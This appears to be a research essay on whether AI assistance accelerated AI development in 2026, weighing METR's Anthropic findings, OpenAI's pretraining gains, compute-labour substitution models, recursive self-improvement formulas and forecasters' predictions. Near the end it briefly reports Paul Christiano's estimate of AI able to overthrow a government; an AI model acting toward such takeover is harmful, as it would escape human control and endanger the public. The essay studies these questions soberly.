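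The acceleration may instead reflect one unusually large step by Anthropic, the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses leaked information that this model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the larger size produced the gain, progress might slow again once the training compute of later models returns to its trend.

A single jump can easily look like a faster trend. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and a larger model adds ten more at once, the index rises by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, and by 15 again the next. Models released after the jump are therefore the best test of whether the trend has sped up, but several of Anthropic's are private.

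Mowshowitz thinks the single jump is a defensible reading of the public models but not of the unreleased ones, which kept improving quickly. With the latest internal models, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. One would also expect this rise if AI assistance were still adding speed, though it is well within METR's margin of error.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart to test a mixture of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the scores quite well. So the jump could account for part of the 1.9-fold acceleration, but a substantial part would remain.

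The unreleased models may also not all be independent evidence. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same pretrained models. METR's training compute data are evidence against the jump being the full explanation, since a larger model usually needs a larger training run, but Anthropic could have fit one such run within a budget that was growing at its normal rate.

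### OpenAI's backlog

OpenAI's history differs from Anthropic's, so an explanation that works for OpenAI may not apply to Anthropic. The cause of the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw thinks ordinary human research could explain it.

In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers continued to have ideas and its supply of chips grew. Once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the ideas at once and then use the spare compute for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one much larger run.

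The sequence is plausible, but the first step seems to have achieved little by itself. GPT-5.5, released in April and probably the model called Spud, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from the year before. Most of the fall came afterwards, so gw's explanation depends mainly on the later, larger runs. AI may also have contributed under this explanation, since agents may have helped to implement the backlog of ideas. If the backlog was the main cause, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used it up.

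Figures on OpenAI's daily work are also hard to reconcile with a very large effect from AI. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of agents, measured in tokens, had risen by about 900 percent since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled progress at one company, one would expect clear signs of it at the other.

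The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, because agents might help people choose better experiments or learn more from each one. It could also level off because no more chips are available. But the contrast shows that the volume of agent activity reveals little about research output, which makes METR's access to internal measures of progress more valuable and the redactions a greater loss.

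### The shares of design search and synthetic data

No public source divides the acceleration between architecture search, synthetic data and everything else. METR's public assessment gives no figures for individual stages of training, as Bot Mutiny points out. METR did see separate measures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as estimates of algorithmic progress, but could not publish the details that might support such a breakdown.

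There is no public evidence that automated architecture search has contributed to the acceleration. Small published searches have found working designs, but no frontier lab has said that an AI system discovered an important part of its current architecture. Google's AlphaEvolve made existing computations faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which is far too little to change a company's overall trend. The labs may be keeping better results secret, so the actual contribution is unknown.

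The case for synthetic data is somewhat stronger. DeepSeek attributes nearly all the post-training gains in V4.1-Flash to larger and more varied collections of model-written tasks. This explains why one model was better than its predecessor, but it does not show that DeepSeek is improving faster than before. DeepSeek's statement also cannot substitute for data from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Synthetic data may also be part of the rival explanation. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs a lot of tasks with checkable answers, and models now write many of them. If nostalgebraist is right that such training changed Anthropic's trend, models could still have contributed to the acceleration by supplying the tasks, without making researchers more productive. It is unclear on which side of METR's 80 percent that contribution would fall.

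Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it allocates compute. Data on compute would help test Tadepalli's argument, particularly if they separated experiments from training. But the share of work AI performs does not show which parts of that work improved the model, since a thousand routine scripts might matter less than one change to the training data.

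A lab could separate the routes with records that it probably already keeps in some form. For each change between two models, it would need to measure how much compute the change saved at equal performance, and note whether it concerned the architecture, synthetic data or something else. It would need the same records for a period before the acceleration. The following invented figures show how the calculation would work:

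| Source of improvement | Compute saved in the earlier year | Compute saved in the later year | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 7% |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 times | 3.0 times | 66% |
| Everything else | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 27% |
| All software | 2.9 times | 8.4 times | 100% |

The savings multiply, so each change's share is calculated from the logarithm of its saving. Software progress is about twice as fast in the later year. The architecture improved at nearly the same rate in both years, so it contributed little to the acceleration. In practice, savings overlap, and the lab would have to train some models with several changes removed together to measure the overlap.

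Even this table would not show what AI contributed. A person may have had the idea for the new synthetic data and used a model only to write it, or an agent may have found the recipe through hundreds of trials. The lab would also have to record who proposed each change, who tested it and how long a comparable change took before agents were available.

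## How far can faster research shorten the wait for a new model?

Faster research can shorten the wait for a new model only so far, because other stages still take time. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build a model: four for coding and design, four for waiting on experiments, three for final training and one for testing. If AI agents make coding and design ten times faster, that stage takes 0.4 months and the whole cycle takes 8.4, so the lab finishes 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding and design took no time at all, the cycle would last eight months, and the lab would finish only 1.5 times as fast.

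A better architecture or better training data can shorten the other stages. In the table below, the new architecture needs half as much compute for the same result, which halves both the wait for experiments and the final training time. The synthetic data lets the model learn the same amount in two-thirds of the training time. All columns except the last are in months.

| Change | Coding and design | Experiments | Final training | Testing | Total | Speed-up |
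|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Faster coding | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| Faster coding and better data | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 1.62 |
| Faster coding and better architecture | 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.45 |
| All three | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.73 |

Ready-made data can also save time in the coding and design stage. If people spent one of those four months writing tasks and collecting text, ready-made data would cut the original cycle to 11 months. A lab whose agents already did this work in a few days would save almost no additional time.

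The table's estimate for architecture is optimistic because it leaves out the experiments needed to find a better design. If those added two months, the cycle with faster coding and a better architecture would last 6.9 months instead of 4.9. The lab might also spend the saved compute on a more capable model. The final training would then still take three months, the experiments would grow along with the model, and the cycle would go back to 8.4 months.

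Delays that depend on people and organizations matter more as everything else speeds up. A second month of testing and approval would lengthen the original 12-month cycle by 8 percent and the 4.4-month cycle by 23 percent. Anthropic's staff already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and OpenAI halted some of its model development twice in 2026.

Developing each model faster does not always mean more frequent releases, because labs work on several models at once. Suppose coding and experiments each take four months, and no stage takes longer. A lab with a separate team and separate chips for each stage can start on the next model as soon as a stage is free, and so finish a model every four months. Making coding ten times faster would not change this interval, because each model would still need four months of experiments. But each model would take 3.6 fewer months to develop,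 so it could include newer ideas.

### Can research labour replace compute?

The time spent waiting for experiments is not fixed. Researchers, human or AI, might stop hopeless runs earlier, choose more informative experiments or learn the same thing from smaller models. In each case, labour does part of the work of compute. Economists describe such exchanges with a constant-elasticity production function:

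F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. As in Kwa's analysis of coding, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and labour. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function.

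The next table shows how many times research effort rises when a lab adds labour but no compute, if both inputs have equal weight:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise, though it can be very high. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought calculates that if ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. The table shows that a lab would approach that limit slowly, since a hundredfold increase in labour gives only a sixfold gain.

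The answer therefore depends on the value of σ, and Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company responded to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix.

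In Whitfill and Wu's baseline version, σ is 2.58, which means that companies used about 28 percent more compute per employee when wages rose by 10 percent relative to the price of compute. If this estimate is right, labour can easily replace compute, and a growing population of AI researchers could keep speeding up research with the chips a lab already has.

Their alternative version counts experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute. Chips became much cheaper per operation over the period, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

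Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, taken from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the baseline estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ above 1 indicates substitutes and a σ below 1 indicates complements, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell which applies.

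Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. A lab with enough research compute for one full-size run could instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. An AI system that could predict full-size results from those small runs would give the lab up to a thousand times as many useful experiments. Architecture search cannot yet make such predictions, since the scaling curves that Lourie and colleagues fitted soon became unreliable at larger sizes. This suggests that labour can replace some compute, but much less than the baseline estimate implies.

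Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's supply of compute was also growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if only labour grew. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher have almost levelled off despite much heavier use of agents, as one would expect if researchers were short of chips.

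GovAI lists several ways around a shortage of compute. Researchers could get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, write more efficient software so that each experiment uses less compute, switch to methods that need less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments at all. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication is close to the last kind, because its engineers could time each candidate program without training a model.

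However, more efficient software may help less than it seems to. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same factor. If the lab responds by training a more capable model with the same compute, an experiment near the new frontier takes as much compute as before, so the lab can run no more of them.

Running the AI researchers also takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists this inference compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, experiments, training compute and good data. A lab could use synthetic data to relieve a shortage of good data, but generating it also takes inference compute.

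### When does the loop feed itself?

So far, labour has been something a lab adds from outside. In recursive self-improvement, better software supplies the labour for the next improvement. GovAI uses a standard formula from the economics of research to describe this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much progress rises with effort, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, E^λ/A^β. If effort stays constant and β is positive, the growth rate falls as the software improves.

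Full automation changes this because AI systems supply all the effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats AI labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency. With a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If λ is smaller, the growing workforce can't keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress slows.

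GovAI reports an estimate by Whitfill that puts λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 percent as long as the one before (2 to the power −0.39). But this assumes that labour provides all the research effort. If labour has a weight of only 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, and compute stays fixed, the effective λ falls to 0.77, and each doubling takes 18 percent longer than the last. The table shows both cases, starting from a doubling time of 12 months:

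| Case | λ | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour provides all the effort | 1.40 | 1.01 | 12 months | 9.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Break-even | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 12 months | 14.2 | 16.7 | 19.8 |

When labour provides all the effort, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to about 51 months, after which the formula gives software of infinite quality. Something would stop the process before then, so the formula can only be used to judge whether growth speeds up at first, not how far it can go.

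Whether the loop keeps accelerating also depends on Whitfill and Wu's σ. If labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on research effort eventually stops the acceleration, unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone would then already produce explosive growth.

Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β. The loop accelerates when r is above 1. Whitfill's estimates give an r of 1.39. According to Whitfill and Wu, an earlier survey by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that r could be above 1, though the evidence differed between fields.

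*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also from Epoch AI, is less favourable to an explosion. It uses growth rates of about 1.1 for software, 1.3 for research compute and 0.85 for labour, and gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort. The combined inputs then grow at about 1.15, so r is about 0.96 when compute and labour grow together. If compute stops growing, only labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, can still increase, and the effective r falls to about 0.3.

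The gap between 1.39 and 0.3 comes mostly from how the estimates treat compute, and historical data cannot easily show which treatment is right. GovAI explains that software and compute improved together, so gains that seem to come from researchers may have been possible only because compute was growing. The Transformer's advantage, for example, is much larger at high training compute than at low. Whitfill's λ of 1.40 might reflect this problem. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Whitfill and Wu's own model assumes that λ is at most 1.

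GovAI raises other doubts about such estimates. The estimates measure software quality by how efficiently models train, but the loop depends on how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of compute, and the returns to effort may differ between the two. Research labour is also hard to count, because leaving out neighbouring fields misses people who contributed ideas, while including everyone in those fields overstates the input. Finally, economists have tested the formula on industries that grew by a few percent a year, far more slowly than software would improve in an intelligence explosion.

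The experiments proposed in Epoch AI's post would give better evidence than more historical data. They include randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, testing how improvements change with scale, and measuring how much of the gain in software comes from data. The last would be especially useful for judging synthetic data, because an overall measure of efficiency may not distinguish a better dataset from a better training algorithm.

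The formula may also understate what AI could do. In the formula, better software only adds more AI researchers of the same ability, while a real lab could also make them more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do at first. In its analysis, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that need people. In the strictest case, where no task can make up for another, cheap AI labour can speed up research at most fivefold if people must do a fifth of the work. If more capable models reduce that share to a tenth, the limit rises to tenfold, whereas cheaper copies of the same model would leave it at fivefold.

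Coding at Anthropic gives some idea of how strict such limits are. A commenter on Kwa's analysis pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and their other work were a strict bottleneck, useful code could at most double. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code as before. Either the other work limits them less strictly, or much of the additional code adds little to the research.

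No lab has yet reached the stage that the condition λ > β describes. People still supply much of the research effort, so doubling the software's efficiency does not double the total effort. The acceleration at Anthropic, which METR estimates at roughly twofold, is therefore not evidence that λ exceeds β. A large one-time productivity gain from coding agents could produce the same acceleration even if returns were too low to sustain a loop.

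### What forecasters expect

AI systems have recently solved many famous mathematics problems in quick succession. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, as overfeed.news quotes him. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) summarizes some of the evidence: between March and October, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent, and Codex has contributed to insights about pretraining.

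The agents' success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast, but they still failed or needed help more than half the time, even though the tasks took less than a working day. The contribution to pretraining insights is more relevant but much vaguer. Pachocki forecast only what might happen and the earliest it could, so he would not be wrong if it didn't happen in 2027.

He also expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the pre-2026 rate, that would take almost three years. His timetable therefore depends on loss continuing to fall at the recent rate.

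In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the same comparison with mathematics but reaches much stronger conclusions. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

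Patel was impressed by how much AI achieved in mathematics without showing much ability to ask new questions. One system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks this kind of problem-solving is even more valuable in AI research, where labs mainly care whether a recipe trains better models and have little need for new theory. Persistence and knowledge of many fields may be enough to find such recipes. He gives the example of the Transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues someone could have invented two years earlier, since researchers knew about attention before 2017.

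The comparison is weaker for changes that matter at frontier scale. Checking a finished proof takes almost no compute, while checking a new architecture requires training models, and a frontier run takes months. An agent can try a thousand proofs and discard the 999 that fail, but no lab can train a thousand full-size models and discard the failures. Public tests also only partly support Patel's argument. Prime Intellect's agents came close to the best human optimizer through persistence, but Epoch AI's agents failed to match a post-training method invented by people.

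Patel's forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, and says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. A lab could therefore have AI systems doing research well before other employers could replace most of their staff.

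In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. He means a loop in which AI systems keep making better use of a fixed supply of chips and non-synthetic data, through many orders of magnitude. He does not think the evidence supports a higher figure. His median date for full automation is 2040.

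Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50 percent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Once they have, he expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear relatively quickly as progress accelerates. Erdil asks whether the loop can run on existing compute and data, while Kokotajlo expects it to remove the need for so much data. Neither can point to a measurement that settles whether the loop would do this.

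The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast is close to Kokotajlo's. He gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Some forecasts extend a trend. According to Patel, the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to more than 26 percent in August. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the tasks that agents took over first were probably the easiest to hand over. The remaining tasks include choosing research directions, where progress on public tests has been much slower.

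In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's model gave a somewhat later date for the takeoff, roughly spring 2028. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, started from Greenblatt's estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. From that point, the model's default version took about two more years to reach the takeoff. This version used Kokotajlo's median values for the model's inputs, and other values would give other dates.

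### How earlier forecasts compare with 2026

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research in 2026 were mostly too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one either. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up, which Mowshowitz calculates is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others that many readers considered extreme.

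How badly Greenblatt's forecast missed depends on which part of the acceleration one compares with it. METR's main figure of 1.9 includes every cause, while a forecast of the speed-up from AI should be compared only with AI's share:

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (METR's main figure) | 80% (METR) | 1.72 times |
| 1.9 times | 44% (Tadepalli's argument) | 1.40 times |
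| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 80% | 1.32 times |

On METR's preferred figures, Greenblatt's forecast was clearly too low. If the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, the speed-up from AI was just above the top of his range. His forecast also covered the whole year, whereas METR finished its work in late October, when the models were much better than in January.

Todd's analysis has also partly failed. In spring, he thought the jump in capability with Mythos Preview was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, and he doubted that AI assistance could explain it. METR's data on training compute and Anthropic's later unreleased models have since counted against these explanations. But Todd had allowed for this outcome, saying that continued progress above the trend would be a sign that the acceleration was real.

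Todd also suggested watching the price of compute. If AI systems become good researchers, chips that can run them should become more valuable. The price of compute had historically fallen by about 30 percent a year, but it rose by about 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. He noted that demand for coding products could also explain the increase. Higher chip prices would make it more expensive for a lab to run the experiments that AI researchers propose, which could also slow the loop.

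Pachocki's record is better but harder to score, because he gave neither a number nor a date. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell sharply, though he had the advantage of knowing what his company was training.
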